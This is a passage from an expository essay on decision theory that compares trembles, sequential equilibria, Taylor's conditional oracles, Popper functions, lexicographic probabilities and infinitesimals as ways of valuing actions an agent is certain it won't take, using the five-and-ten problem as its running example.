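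These figures depend on an assumption about the imagined agents, namely that they keep the certain agent's opinion about counterfeits. Nothing in the certain agent's unconditional credences requires this. In each row below, the agent takes the five in all other cases, with the usual 5% chance of a counterfeit:

| Credence in a genuine ten | Credence in a counterfeit ten | P(genuine given ten) | Value of the ten in the limit |
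|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9e | 0.1e | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5e | 0.5e | 0.5 | 5 |
| e² | e | e / (1 + e) | 0 |

As e goes to zero, all three rows approach the same credences, in which the two credences for the ten are zero. A limit therefore supplies the missing value only if something else restricts which imagined agents count. Game theorists have worked on such restrictions since the 1960s, because players must often judge moves they are certain nobody will make.

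### A threat nobody has to carry out

Suppose a shop is the only one in town and a rival is deciding whether to open there. If the rival enters, the shop can share the market or start a price war. The payoffs come from a game in van Damme (2002), *Strategic Equilibrium*, with the story added:

| | Rival's payoff | Shop's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, shop shares | 3 | 1 |
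| Rival enters, shop fights | 1 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium the rival enters and the shop shares. In another, the shop plans to fight and the rival stays out. The rival can't gain by entering, since its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. The shop can't gain by changing its plan either, because its expected payoff is

1 × 2 + 0 × (its payoff after entry) = 2,

whatever it plans to do after entry. Zero multiplies the cost of the price war, just as zero multiplied the unknown value of the ten-dollar bill. Yet if the rival did enter, fighting would leave the shop with 0 instead of 1, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat.

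In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that strategies should form a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, a part of the game that could be a game by itself. Once the rival has entered, the rest of the game is a subgame in which only the shop chooses, and the test requires it to share. But no subgame begins where a player has to move without knowing exactly what has happened so far, so the test cannot be applied there. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, therefore replaced it with a stricter one.

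The stricter test uses trembles. At each decision point a player makes a mistake with probability ε, and σ(c) is the probability that a mistake results in option c. Every option has a positive σ. A player who intends to choose c with probability s(c) then actually chooses it with probability

(1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c).

Mistakes at different decision points are independent, and ε does not depend on what the player intended. Every part of the game can now be reached with positive probability. An equilibrium of this perturbed game consists of intentions that are best for each player, given everyone's mistakes. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* of the original game is a limit of such equilibria as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one if its players never forget what they knew or did.

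The shop's threat fails this test. If the rival plans to stay out but enters by mistake with probability e, a plan to fight is worth 2(1 − e) to the shop and a plan to share is worth 2(1 − e) + e. Sharing is better by e, so the shop intends to share in every perturbed game, and the rival does better by entering.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, reach a similar result by specifying what each player would believe at every decision point, including those the players don't expect to reach. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions. Each player's strategy must be the best one from every decision point onwards, given the beliefs there. The beliefs must also be limits of ordinary conditional probabilities, calculated from strategies that give every move a positive probability and that approach the players' actual strategies.

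The two definitions differ over ties. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both plan to choose B, neither can gain by switching, and the plan counts as a sequential equilibrium. But if the other player chooses A by mistake with probability e, then A is worth e and B is worth 0. A is therefore better for every positive e, but the two options tie in the limit. Selten compares the options before taking the limit and so excludes B, while Kreps and Wilson compare them only at the limit. Van Damme reports that the definitions still agree for almost all payoffs.

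### Which mistake was it?

The price war becomes harder to dismiss if the rival can enter in two ways. Suppose it can open a strong store, with the payoffs above, or a weak one. A weak store earns the rival nothing whether the shop shares or fights, and gives the shop 1 for sharing and 1.5 for fighting. The shop sees that the rival has entered but can't tell which kind of store it has opened. If the shop has credence w that the store is weak, fighting is worth 1.5w and sharing is worth 1, so it should fight when w is above 2/3.

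If the rival plans to stay out, w depends entirely on the trembles:

| P(strong entry by mistake) | P(weak entry by mistake) | Limit of w | Value of fighting | Shop's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | 1/2 | 0.75 | Shares |
| e | e² | 0 | 0 | Shares |
| e² | e | 1 | 1.5 | Fights |

In the last row, for example, w is e / (e + e²), or 1 / (1 + e), which approaches 1 as e goes to zero. A theorist can produce any value of w from 0 to 1 by giving weak entry a probability of w × e and strong entry a probability of (1 − w) × e, because the probabilities of both mistakes go to zero but their ratio stays the same.

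The threat therefore returns in the last row, where the shop would fight and so the rival stays out. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect because Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles. Some game theorists have narrowed the choice of sequence. John Harsanyi and Selten considered equilibria in which all mistakes are equally likely, as in the first row. Roger Myerson assumed that mistakes are much less likely when they reduce a player's payoff more. If the shop would fight, the rival earns 1 from a strong store and 0 from a weak one, so weak entry is the worse mistake and the second row applies.

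Both rules exclude the threat here, but they can lead to different choices. If the payoff from fighting a weak store were 3 instead of 1.5, a shop that thought the two mistakes equally likely would value fighting at 1.5 and would fight, but under Myerson's rule it would still share. Neither rule follows from the players' preferences or original credences.

Even the way a theorist divides up the rival's decision affects the result. Suppose the rival first decides whether to enter and then which store to open. Once it has entered, a strong store is better for it whether or not the shop fights, so it opens a weak one only if it makes a second mistake. The chance of a second mistake goes to zero, so w does too, and the threat fails. Van Damme observes that the change in description seems inessential, since the shop has the same information when it decides whether to fight. Similarly, the probability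 for a great circle on the sphere depended on the family of circles to which it belonged.

Kreps and Wilson's limits also have a more technical defect. A player's beliefs after a surprise can be limits in the required sense without fitting any single new conjecture about what strategies the other players are using, though one might expect them to fit one. Kreps and Ramey (1987) correct Kreps and Wilson on this point in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

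### A slip or a different kind of player

Selten's independent mistakes also imply that a player who has just made one is no more likely to make another. That is a strong assumption about what a surprising move shows. Consider a game in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop or go on, adapted from one in lecture slides by Pacuit and Roy:

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
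| Ann stops at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at his turn | 1 | 6 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 7 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 8 |

*Backward induction* solves the game from the end. Ann would stop at her second turn to get 7 rather than 6. Since Bob therefore expects 5 if he goes on, he would stop to get 6. Ann then expects 1 if she goes on at her first turn, so she stops at once to get 2.

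Suppose that Ann goes on at her first turn. If this was a slip, Bob should expect her to stop next time and should stop now. But she may be someone who always goes on. Let q be Bob's credence that she will go on again. Going on is worth 5 + 3q to him, which is more than 6 if q is above 1/3. Suppose that before the game he gave probability e to a slip by an ordinary Ann and probability t to her being someone who always goes on. After her first move, the probability that she always goes on is about t / (t + e). If t equals e, this is about 1/2 and Bob should go on. If t is e², it is close to zero and he should stop.

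If an ordinary Ann foresaw that Bob would go on, she would have a reason to go on herself, since she could then collect 7 instead of 2. Bob would therefore also have to allow for the possibility that she made her surprising move for this reason, and not through a slip or because of an unusual character.

In 1978 Selten illustrated the practical side of this with a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of a fixed number of towns, one after another. By backward induction, the chain should share every market, because fighting in the last town deters nobody, so fighting in the town before doesn't either, and so on. Most people expect the chain to fight early to scare off later rivals. Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to how people behave. Others changed the model and found that if the rivals give even a tiny probability to the chain's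 actually preferring to fight, the chain acts as if it has that preference and the rivals stay out, as long as many towns remain.

Economists have also disagreed about what perfectly rational players would do. In 1987 Ken Binmore questioned whether such players would keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it. Philip Reny argued that the usual assumption undermines itself. The assumption is that the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This stops being true once a player makes a plainly irrational move, so a theory built on the assumption can't determine what should happen next.

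Aumann (1995) replied in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* with a proof that if rationality is common knowledge, the players reach the outcome given by backward induction. The proof relies on the claim that each player would act rationally at every turn, including turns that the player knows will never come. The material conditional is too weak to express this, since it is automatically true when the turn never comes. In interpreting the stronger conditional, Aumann supposes that Bob gets a turn but holds the players' plans and knowledge fixed. Robert Stalnaker reached the opposite conclusion by allowing that if Bob did get a turn, he might have changed his mind about Ann, and then going on might be rational for him. Each theorem is correct on its author's reading of the conditional, so the dispute is about how to suppose something that one is certain is false.

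Bob can follow backward induction without contradicting himself. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player needs to know only that the players are rational at later turns, not at earlier ones. Bob can admit that Ann has just blundered as long as he is sure she won't do it again. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that explaining blunders as trembles, or slips by otherwise perfect players, is logically consistent, but doubts that it is realistic.

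An agent that is certain it will take the five has to make the same judgment about itself. Taking the ten could mean that it had a harmless accident, or that it was a different kind of agent, perhaps a broken one. Trembles are useful to the agent because they specify that taking the ten would be a harmless accident.

### Taylor's conditional oracles

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* builds an EDT agent on this principle. Reflective oracles left the agent free to take either bill because they placed no constraint on questions about null actions. Taylor replaces them with *conditional oracles*, which compare two conditional probabilities. The agent asks whether a good outcome is more likely given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five. An answer of 1 means the ten and 0 means the five, and the agent takes the indicated bill.

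The comparison avoids division by using products. If G is a good outcome, the answer must be 1 when

P(G and ten) × P(five) > P(G and five) × P(ten),

and 0 when the left side is smaller. If the agent never takes the ten, both sides are zero and either answer is acceptable. That is the old problem again, and Taylor removes it in stages.

1. Take a finite set of programs, each certain to finish. They can ask only finitely many questions, so there are finitely many complete sets of answers. Each set is one possible oracle.
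2. Let Q be a probability distribution over these oracles. It is *fully mixed* if every possible oracle has a positive probability.
3. Q *weakly leads to* another distribution, R, if R gives correct answers to questions about what happens under Q. Where both sides of the comparison are equal, R may give any answer.
4. Now keep only the pairs of Q and R that are limits of other pairs, Qₙ and Rₙ, in which Qₙ is fully mixed and weakly leads to Rₙ. Mathematicians call this step taking a *closure*.
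5. Q *leads to* every R that remains paired with it, and to every weighted average of those.
6. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

The fourth stage is the most important. An answer about a null action is no longer arbitrary, because it must be a limit of correct answers about distributions in which the action has nonzero probability.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists, as with ordinary reflective oracles. The rule that assigns to each Q the set of distributions it leads to must satisfy three conditions. First, each set must be convex, which the averaging in stage 5 guarantees. (Taylor had not worked out whether the sets would be convex without it.) Second, each set must be nonempty. To show this, Taylor mixes Q with a little of some fully mixed distribution, finds a correct R for the mixture, and repeats this with less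 and less mixing. The resulting distributions all lie in a bounded space, so some of them converge to a limit, and Q leads to that limit. Third, if a sequence of Qs and the Rs they lead to both converge, the limit of the Qs must lead to the limit of the Rs. Stage 4 provides this for the original pairs, and Taylor shows that averaging preserves it. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* describes rules of this kind as "a lot like" continuous functions.

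To prove that the agent takes the ten, let the ten have a utility of 1 and the five a utility of 0.

1. If Q is reflective, it is an average of limits of distributions Rₙ, each of which answers correctly about some fully mixed Qₙ.
2. Under Qₙ, some oracles answer 1 and others answer 0, and all have positive probability. The agent therefore has some chance of taking each bill.
3. Both conditional probabilities are defined. A good outcome has probability 1 given the ten and 0 given the five.
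4. Rₙ must therefore answer 1 with certainty.
5. Every limit of such distributions also answers 1 with certainty, and so does every average of the limits. The agent takes the ten.

The bad fixed point, in which the oracle always answers 0, weakly leads to itself, but it is not reflective because every fully mixed distribution near it leads to the answer 1. Like Selten's test, the construction compares the options before taking the limit, so it keeps the answer even where the difference between two values goes to zero.

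*A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT (part 1)* describes the agent as learning from an endless series of imaginary agents that explore less and less. The agent itself never explores. This separates the five-and-ten problem from cases in which an agent can only learn about an action by trying it. In that post's example, doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and the agent can only find out by opening one. An agent with a conditional oracle can reliably take the ten dollars and still leave the doors shut, but if the doors are harmless, it may never find out. Taking the limit gives the agent the values implied by its model of the world, but doesn't correct errors in that model.

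### More than two actions

An oracle that answers 0 or 1 can compare only two options, so Taylor splits an agent with three actions into two parts. The first part either takes one action or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. In Taylor's example, the actions have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. The first part can take 1/2 or pass control, and the second chooses between 0 and 1. The first part correctly passes control, and the agent gets 1.

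In a later comment, Taylor found that a different order breaks the construction. Suppose the first part chooses between 0 and passing control, and the second chooses between 1/2 and 1. The agent may then settle for 1/2. The two parts consult the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated, and the definition allows a sequence such as this:

| First part | Second part | Probability | Utility |
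|---|---|---|---|
| Passes control | Chooses 1/2 | 1 − e − 2e² | 1/2 |
| Passes control | Chooses 1 | e² | 1 |
| Takes 0 | Chooses 1/2 | e² | 0 |
| Takes 0 | Chooses 1 | e | 0 |

When the second part chooses 1, the first part has usually taken 0, so the expected utility given that choice is only e² / (e + e²), or about 0.01 if e is 0.01. Choosing 1/2 is worth almost exactly 1/2, so the second part prefers it. The first part prefers passing control, which is also worth about 1/2, to taking 0. With these correct answers, both parts keep doing what they were already doing, and in the limit the agent gets 1/2 with certainty.

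Taylor calls this an "irrational threat". Like the shop's price war, it deters a choice and never has to be carried out, but here the two parts have exactly the same goal. An oracle with more than two answers could compare all three actions directly and avoid the problem for a single choice. Taylor still considered the problem serious for agents that make several decisions in a row and for groups of agents with a common goal. A comment on *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT (part 1)* compares the problem to a well-known result about repeated games, in which players who want the same thing can be stuck with a bad outcome because each would punish any departure from it.

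Selten's independent trembles would remove this threat. If each part errs separately with probability e, the first part still passes control with probability 1 − e when the second chooses 1. That choice is then worth 1 − e, and the second part makes it. Splitting up an agent can still have odd effects. Van Damme describes a player who can rely either on someone else's next move or on her own. She gets 1 if the move goes as planned and 0 otherwise. If her mistakes have probability 2e and the other person's have probability e, relying on herself is worth 1 − 2e and relying on the other person is worth 1 − e. She therefore relies on the other person for every positive e, although neither makes mistakes in the limit.

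Independence also removes correlations that EDT is meant to use. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate, and consider what each should expect from defecting:

| Mistakes in the imagined games | Cooperating is worth about | Defecting is worth about |
|---|---|---|
| The two players usually err together | 2 | 1 |
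| The two players err independently | 2 | 3 |

When two players share a conditional oracle, the first row makes mutual cooperation self-consistent. Mutual defection is also self-consistent, because the definition allows mistakes to be independent, and in that case a player who expects the other to defect gets about 0 by cooperating. So Taylor's definition often allows several outcomes, whereas only defection remains if mistakes must be independent.

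A comment on the same post points out that conditional oracles guarantee that conditional probabilities exist, but let other agents behave "insanely" in the rare cases those probabilities depend on. It suggests looking for beliefs in which no agent takes an action that is worse than its alternatives in every possible case, even after another agent has done something unexpected. This would be enough for the split agent. Taking 0 is always worse than passing control, so the second part could safely choose 1.

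### Correlations that survive the limit

Making an error less likely doesn't change what the error is evidence of. In the cosmic-ray example, the ten was worth 2 whether faults were common or rare, because the agent took it only after a fault. So it is also worth 2 in the limit, and an agent that takes the limit still chooses the five.

A random device that sometimes makes the agent take the ten for no reason can help here too, but only if faults become rare quickly enough in comparison. Let d be the probability that the device selects the ten and f the probability of a fault, and let both go to zero:

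| How faults compare with the device | P(fault given ten) in the limit | Value of the ten in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| f = d² | 0 | 10 |
| f = d | 1/2 | 6 |
| d = f² | 1 | 2 |

The agent takes the ten in the first two rows and the five in the last. In all three rows, it is certain in the limit that neither the device nor a fault will affect it.

Taylor's agent gets the right answer because its imagined errors are in the oracle's answers. The program that describes the world stays the same, so when the oracle gives an unexpected answer, the agent picks up an ordinary ten-dollar bill and its circuits are still sound. If that program makes 10% of tens counterfeit in every case, the agent also keeps its opinion about counterfeits. But this works only if the world doesn't react to the errors. Taylor mentions as a weakness that the nearby oracles are not reflective, so the agent's values come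 from situations in which its oracle is slightly wrong.

In the troll example, the world does react, because the troll punishes exploration. For an agent that never crosses the bridge deliberately, crossing is worth −10 however rarely it explores, so the limit is −10 and the agent stays off the bridge. For an agent that almost always crosses deliberately, the limit is 10 and it keeps crossing. Both policies are self-confirming, as both choices of bill were before Taylor's construction. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* leaves open whether some version of the troll can defeat a conditional oracle. A comment on *Troll Bridge* gives a general method for trying to construct such a troll, which is to change the troll whenever someone modifies the agent, so that it punishes whatever now counts as crossing for a "dumb reason".

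## Conditional probability as a basic notion, layered probabilities and infinitesimals

A theorist who takes limits works out what an agent should think of the ten by imagining other agents that sometimes slip. The agent could instead have its own opinion about the ten. If conditional probabilities are basic, rather than ratios of other probabilities, an agent can be certain that it will take the five and still think the bill is 90% likely to be genuine given that it takes the ten. Hájek recommends this change to probability theory, and Joyce and La Mura rely on it to rank options that an agent has rejected.

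### Popper functions

A *Popper function* assigns probabilities to pairs of propositions, the second of which is the condition. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti with the first formal theories of this kind, in the 1930s, and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi with most of the axioms now in use. They are:

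- *Certainty of the condition:* P(Y given Y) = 1.
- *Addition:* if W and X cannot both be true, then P(W or X given Y) = P(W given Y) + P(X given Y).
- *Product rule:* P(X and Y given Z) = P(X given Y and Z) × P(Y given Z).

The first axiom meets Hájek's demand that a possible proposition have probability 1 given itself. An unconditional probability is now the probability given something trivially true, such as "it is raining or it isn't". If Z is trivial, the product rule reduces to its familiar form, which doesn't fix probabilities given Y when Y is null. But the rule must also hold for every other Z that the agent can condition on, and Y may have positive probability given some of these.

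A Popper function need not allow every proposition as a condition. Halpern requires that an agent that can condition on a proposition can also condition on anything weaker that follows from it. To see why, suppose an agent compares four possibilities, but only two at a time. It thinks that

- the third is twice as likely as the first,
- the first and the second are equally likely,
- the second is twice as likely as the fourth, and
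- the fourth and the third are equally likely.

Each comparison is acceptable by itself, and the three axioms don't connect them, but together they imply that the third possibility is four times as likely as itself. Halpern's requirement rules out this combination, because the agent must also have probabilities given that one of the four possibilities is true, and no such probabilities fit all the comparisons.

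These rules still don't guarantee that every action has a value, because ordinary conditional probability satisfies all of them if null propositions are not allowed as conditions. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) use Popper functions to model agents that may learn something they were certain was false. They point out that an agent can satisfy their version of the axioms by giving every proposition probability 1 on any null condition. Given that it takes the ten, such an agent would be certain that the bill is genuine and also certain that it is counterfeit, just as with the material conditional. A decision theory therefore also has to require that the agent can condition on every available action and that the result is an ordinary probability function.

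### Three bills

Put the one-dollar bill, which is certain to be genuine, back on the table. While it is undecided, the agent gives a credence of 0.5 to taking the ten, 0.3 to taking the five and 0.2 to taking the one. It then settles on the ten and becomes certain that it will take it. It can keep its opinions about the other bills as probabilities given that it doesn't take the ten:

| | Probability | Probability given that the agent doesn't take the ten |
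|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten, genuine | 0.9 | 0 |
| Takes the ten, counterfeit | 0.1 | 0 |
| Takes the five, genuine | 0 | 0.57 |
| Takes the five, counterfeit | 0 | 0.03 |
| Takes the one | 0 | 0.4 |

In the product rule, let X be "the bill is genuine", Y "the agent takes the five" and Z "the agent doesn't take the ten". Then

0.57 = P(genuine given five) × 0.6,

so the probability that the bill is genuine given that the agent takes the five is 0.95. The five is worth 4.75 and the one is worth 1, so the agent ranks the five above the one even though it is certain that it will take neither. As with the ratio formula, it doesn't matter how the agent divides its credence between the two rejected bills. If it were also certain that it would take the five if it didn't take the ten, it would need a third column for the one.

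These are the agent's present opinions, so it can revise them. Jeffrey's agent had trouble when it learned, after settling on the ten, that the five on the table was a forgery. An agent with both columns can condition each on the news. The ten is still worth 9 and the one 1, but the five is now worth 0, so the agent ranks the one above the five.

The walker with the umbrella can also say that leaving it behind makes no difference to the weather, which she couldn't express with the ratio formula. After a forecast of rain, she gives rain a probability of 0.73, and she still gives it 0.73 on the condition that she leaves the umbrella. This is a substantive opinion, and from it she can calculate that leaving the umbrella has a value of 2.73, which she needed to apply Good's theorem to herself.

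Halpern points out that independence then depends on the direction in which one checks it. The student who is certain that she won't study has a 0.2 chance of passing, but a 0.9 chance given that she studies, so studying is relevant to passing. But the probability that she studies is zero, and it is still zero given that she passes, so passing seems irrelevant to studying. With ordinary probabilities, relevance in one direction implies relevance in the other.

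### Joyce's revision of EDT

Joyce puts a Popper function in place of the ratio in the basic equation of EDT:

V(B) = sum over states S of P(S // B) × u(B and S).

The double slash marks a probability that can have a value even when P(B) is zero. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* applies the equation to someone who has irrevocably decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's puzzle. She is certain that she won't take just one box, but she can still judge that doing so would be better news. With the earlier figures, taking one box is worth £950,000 by this measure and taking both is worth £51,000.

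The revised equation needs a new justification. Decision theorists usually defend a formula for expected utility with a *representation theorem*, which proves that an agent whose judgments satisfy certain axioms ranks its options according to the formula, for some probabilities and utilities. Jeffrey's theory rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which covers only propositions that are not null for the agent. Joyce's theorem also covers null actions. It starts from judgments that X supposing C is at least as likely as Y supposing D, and judgments that X supposing C is at least as desirable as Y supposing D, where C and D can differ.

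Joyce's proof takes one supposition at a time. Joyce assumes that an agent's beliefs and preferences under a supposition obey the same laws as its ordinary ones. A theorem like Bolker's then gives each supposition its own probability function and utility scale. The scales can have different units and zero points, but two points of comparison are enough to align them. For example, suppose that two propositions are worth 8 and 2 on the scale for one supposition, and that the agent finds them exactly as desirable as two propositions worth 6 and 3 on the scale for another. The conversion must multiply the second scale by (8 − 2) / (6 − 3) = 2 and then subtract 4, which turns 6 into 8 and 3 into 2.

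Further axioms ensure that a chain of such comparisons connects every pair of suppositions, and that a fully described outcome is equally desirable under every supposition. Joyce proves that exactly one suitable assignment of conditional probabilities then exists, and that the utility scale is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. For EDT, an additional axiom about comparative beliefs makes the conditional probabilities a Popper function.

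The theorem shows that an agent can value null actions systematically. But it assumes the agent already has detailed opinions about what is likely supposing that it takes the ten, and it gives no method for forming them.

### Layers of probability

Economists developed another version of the idea for players who must think about moves they don't expect. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) give an agent an ordered list of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility under the first distribution. If the acts tie, the agent compares them under the second, and so on.

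Their example is a die that almost always lands on a face. The first layer gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. Suppose one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is 1, the bets tie in the first layer and the second layer favors the bet that includes the edges, so no value of v makes the agent indifferent. This violates the *Archimedean axiom* of ordinary decision theory, which prevents one consideration from being infinitely more important than another. Blume and colleagues therefore replace it with a weaker axiom.

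To condition on an event, the agent drops every layer in which the event has probability zero and applies the ratio formula to the rest. The two columns of the table for the three bills are layers. To condition on taking the five, the agent drops the first layer and divides 0.57 by 0.6 in the second.

Layers also distinguish two kinds of probability-zero event, as Levi wanted. With only the two layers above, the die landing on an edge has probability zero in the first layer but not in the second, so the agent still takes it into account. Landing on a corner has probability zero in both, so the agent has ruled it out entirely and can't condition on it. Adding a third layer for the corners would change that. Easwaran saw no use for probabilities conditional on something an agent has completely ruled out. An agent with layers can agree and still need a probability conditional on taking the five.

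Roger Myerson's *conditional probability systems* are closer to Popper functions. They give the agent a probability distribution for every nonempty set of states and link the distributions by the product rule. Blume and colleagues report that these systems correspond exactly to lists of layers in which each state has positive probability in only one layer. The first layer is the agent's initial opinion, and the second is its opinion if everything it first thought possible turns out to be false.

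But the two theories use this information differently. Consider again the shop whose rival is certain to stay out, and suppose that the rival could open only a strong store:

| Shop's plan | Value in the first layer (rival stays out) | Value in the second layer (rival enters) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after entry | 2 | 1 |
| Fights after entry | 2 | 0 |

Under the dictionary rule, the second layer breaks the tie, so the shop plans to share from the start. Under Myerson's theory, the shop is indifferent between the plans beforehand and prefers sharing only after conditioning on the rival's entry. Blume and colleagues want agents to satisfy *admissibility*, which forbids choosing an act that is never better than another and sometimes worse. The dictionary rule guarantees admissibility when every state has positive probability in some layer, but Myerson's preferences do not guarantee it. In a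 sequel, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) use layers to characterize trembling-hand perfect equilibrium without a sequence of trembles.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

A different way to keep the second layer is to give it an infinitesimal weight. Mathematicians can add an infinitesimal number, ε, to the real numbers and still add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. An agent can then give the first layer a weight of 1 − ε and the second a weight of ε:

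| | Infinitesimal probability |
|---|---|
| Takes the ten, genuine | 0.9 × (1 − ε) |
| Takes the ten, counterfeit | 0.1 × (1 − ε) |
| Takes the five, genuine | 0.57ε |
| Takes the five, counterfeit | 0.03ε |
| Takes the one | 0.4ε |

Every action now has positive probability, so the original ratio formula works. The probability that the bill is genuine given that the agent takes the five is 0.57ε / 0.6ε, which equals 0.95 because ε cancels. The calculation resembles one with trembles, but ε is a fixed infinitesimal, so there is no limit to take.

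An agent with these probabilities isn't certain that it will take the ten. Its credence falls short of 1 by less than any positive real number, so the difference would affect its choice about a bet with ordinary stakes and prices only if the bet was otherwise exactly fair. Levi's test for full belief is a betting rate of exactly 1, and by that test the agent hasn't ruled out taking the five.

### When the versions agree

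In the example, the Popper function, the two layers and the infinitesimal probabilities give each bill the same value. Halpern works out how generally the three approaches agree.

If there are finitely many possible outcomes, each Popper function corresponds to exactly one list of layers that don't overlap. The first layer consists of the probabilities given the smallest set of outcomes with probability 1. In the example, this set contains just the two outcomes in which the agent takes the ten. Conditioning on everything outside that set and again taking the smallest set with probability 1 gives the second layer, which covers the three outcomes for the five and the one. The process continues until no outcomes remain on which the agent can condition.

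In the finite case, every list of layers, even if the layers overlap, also has corresponding infinitesimal probabilities that rank all bets with real-number payoffs the same way, and vice versa. The choice of infinitesimal for ε doesn't affect the ranking.

Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities match less well. They correspond exactly only if we ignore infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, and those differences can affect a choice. Halpern gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and tails with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent with these probabilities prefers a ticket that pays $1 for heads to one that pays $1 for tails, but it would switch if the tails ticket paid any real amount above $1, such as $1.01. Two overlapping layers produce the same behavior, with a fair coin in the first and a coin that always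 lands heads in the second. A Popper function can't reproduce it, because it assigns heads a single real probability. If that probability is 1/2, the agent is indifferent when both tickets pay $1, and if it is any higher, the agent refuses some tails tickets that pay more than $1.

The philosopher Vann McGee proved the correspondence between Popper functions and infinitesimals in 1994 and concluded that the two approaches are equivalent. Halpern's coin example shows that they differ when an agent has to break a tie. The difference has no effect for the three bills, because no infinitesimal could reorder the values 9, 4.75 and 1.

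More differences appear when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random and every number is equally likely. An agent can give each number an infinitesimal probability ε, so that any set of n numbers has probability nε. A Popper function can also treat any two numbers as equally likely, given that one of them was picked. Layers can't represent this, because some layer would have to give every number the same positive probability, and enough numbers together would then have a probability above 1. The example is ruled out if probabilities must add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. Spohn proved in 1986 that layers and Popper functions then correspond again, although the list of layers may be infinitely long. Infinitesimal probabilities can still express some rankings that layers can't.

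### Values that ordinary credences do not constrain

A Popper function can assign a sensible value to taking the ten, but the axioms don't require it to. Pruss (2015) shows this in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* by combining any two Popper functions, P and Q, that cover the same propositions and have values for every possible condition. The combined function, R, equals P whenever the condition has positive probability under P and equals Q otherwise. R is also a Popper function.

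The only axiom that could cause trouble is the product rule, since it involves two different conditions, Z and "Y and Z". There are three cases:

1. If both have positive probability under P, every term comes from P, which obeys the rule.
2. If Z has probability zero under P, so does "Y and Z". Every term then comes from Q, which also obeys the rule.
3. If Z has positive probability but "Y and Z" has none, the term from Q is P(X given Y and Z). It is multiplied by P(Y given Z), which is zero. The left side, P(X and Y given Z), is zero as well, so the rule holds whatever value Q supplies.

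In the example of the three bills, P could contain the agent's sensible opinions, and Q could belong to someone who thinks that every five-dollar bill is counterfeit. The combined agent is certain that it will take the ten, which it values at 9. But it values the five at 0 and ranks it below the one, even though its unconditional credences are the same as before.

The same freedom brings back the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that is certain it will take the five can have a Popper function that makes the ten worthless. Layered probabilities and infinitesimals don't prevent this. For example, with the original bills, the agent could assign probability ε to taking a counterfeit ten and ε² to taking a genuine one. Taking the ten would then have positive probability, but its value would be only infinitesimally above 0.

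One defense is that no axioms for probability determine what an agent should believe. The ordinary axioms allow someone to be 99% sure that all ten-dollar bills are forgeries, as long as their other credences are consistent with this. Nobody concludes that ordinary probability is useless, because the numbers are supposed to come from the agent's evidence. An agent that knows 10% of ten-dollar bills are counterfeit has the same reason to use that figure whether or not it expects to take one.

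This answers part of the objection. Popper functions can't be faulted for permitting foolish opinions. But when a condition has positive probability, ordinary credences determine the probabilities conditional on it, so an agent whose ordinary credences are right will have those conditional probabilities right too. Neither ordinary credences nor experience provides such a check on probabilities conditional on null actions.

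An agent that was once undecided can naturally take its second layer from its earlier credences. In the example, it gave 0.3 to taking the five and 0.2 to taking the one. Dividing each by the 0.5 it gave to not taking the ten yields 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that was certain from the start needs another principle for choosing its second layer. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) argues similarly that, in statistics, probability theory alone leaves inference from null events ambiguous, so a further criterion is necessary. It adds that statisticians should judge the resulting method by how well it serves inference as well as by its mathematical rigor. For a choice between bills, the obvious criterion is to keep beliefs about counterfeits the same whichever bill the agent takes. The axioms of a Popper function don't include this judgment about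 what the choice affects or indicates.

### Symmetry, size and finite menus

Myrvold concludes that probabilities conditional on null propositions are mostly more trouble than they are worth. He asks anyone who uses them to state which conditions they cover and what their values are, rather than just assume that a suitable function exists. He also shows that reasonable demands on such a function can conflict.

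His main example, which comes from the philosopher Cian Dorr, is a fair coin that someone has tossed every day forever and will go on tossing forever. Let "Past" be the proposition that it landed heads on every day before today, and "Future" the proposition that it will land heads on every day after today. Both have probability zero. Suppose an agent thinks that each is possible given that at least one of them is true. It seems that

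- moving every day along by one should make no difference, since no day is special, and
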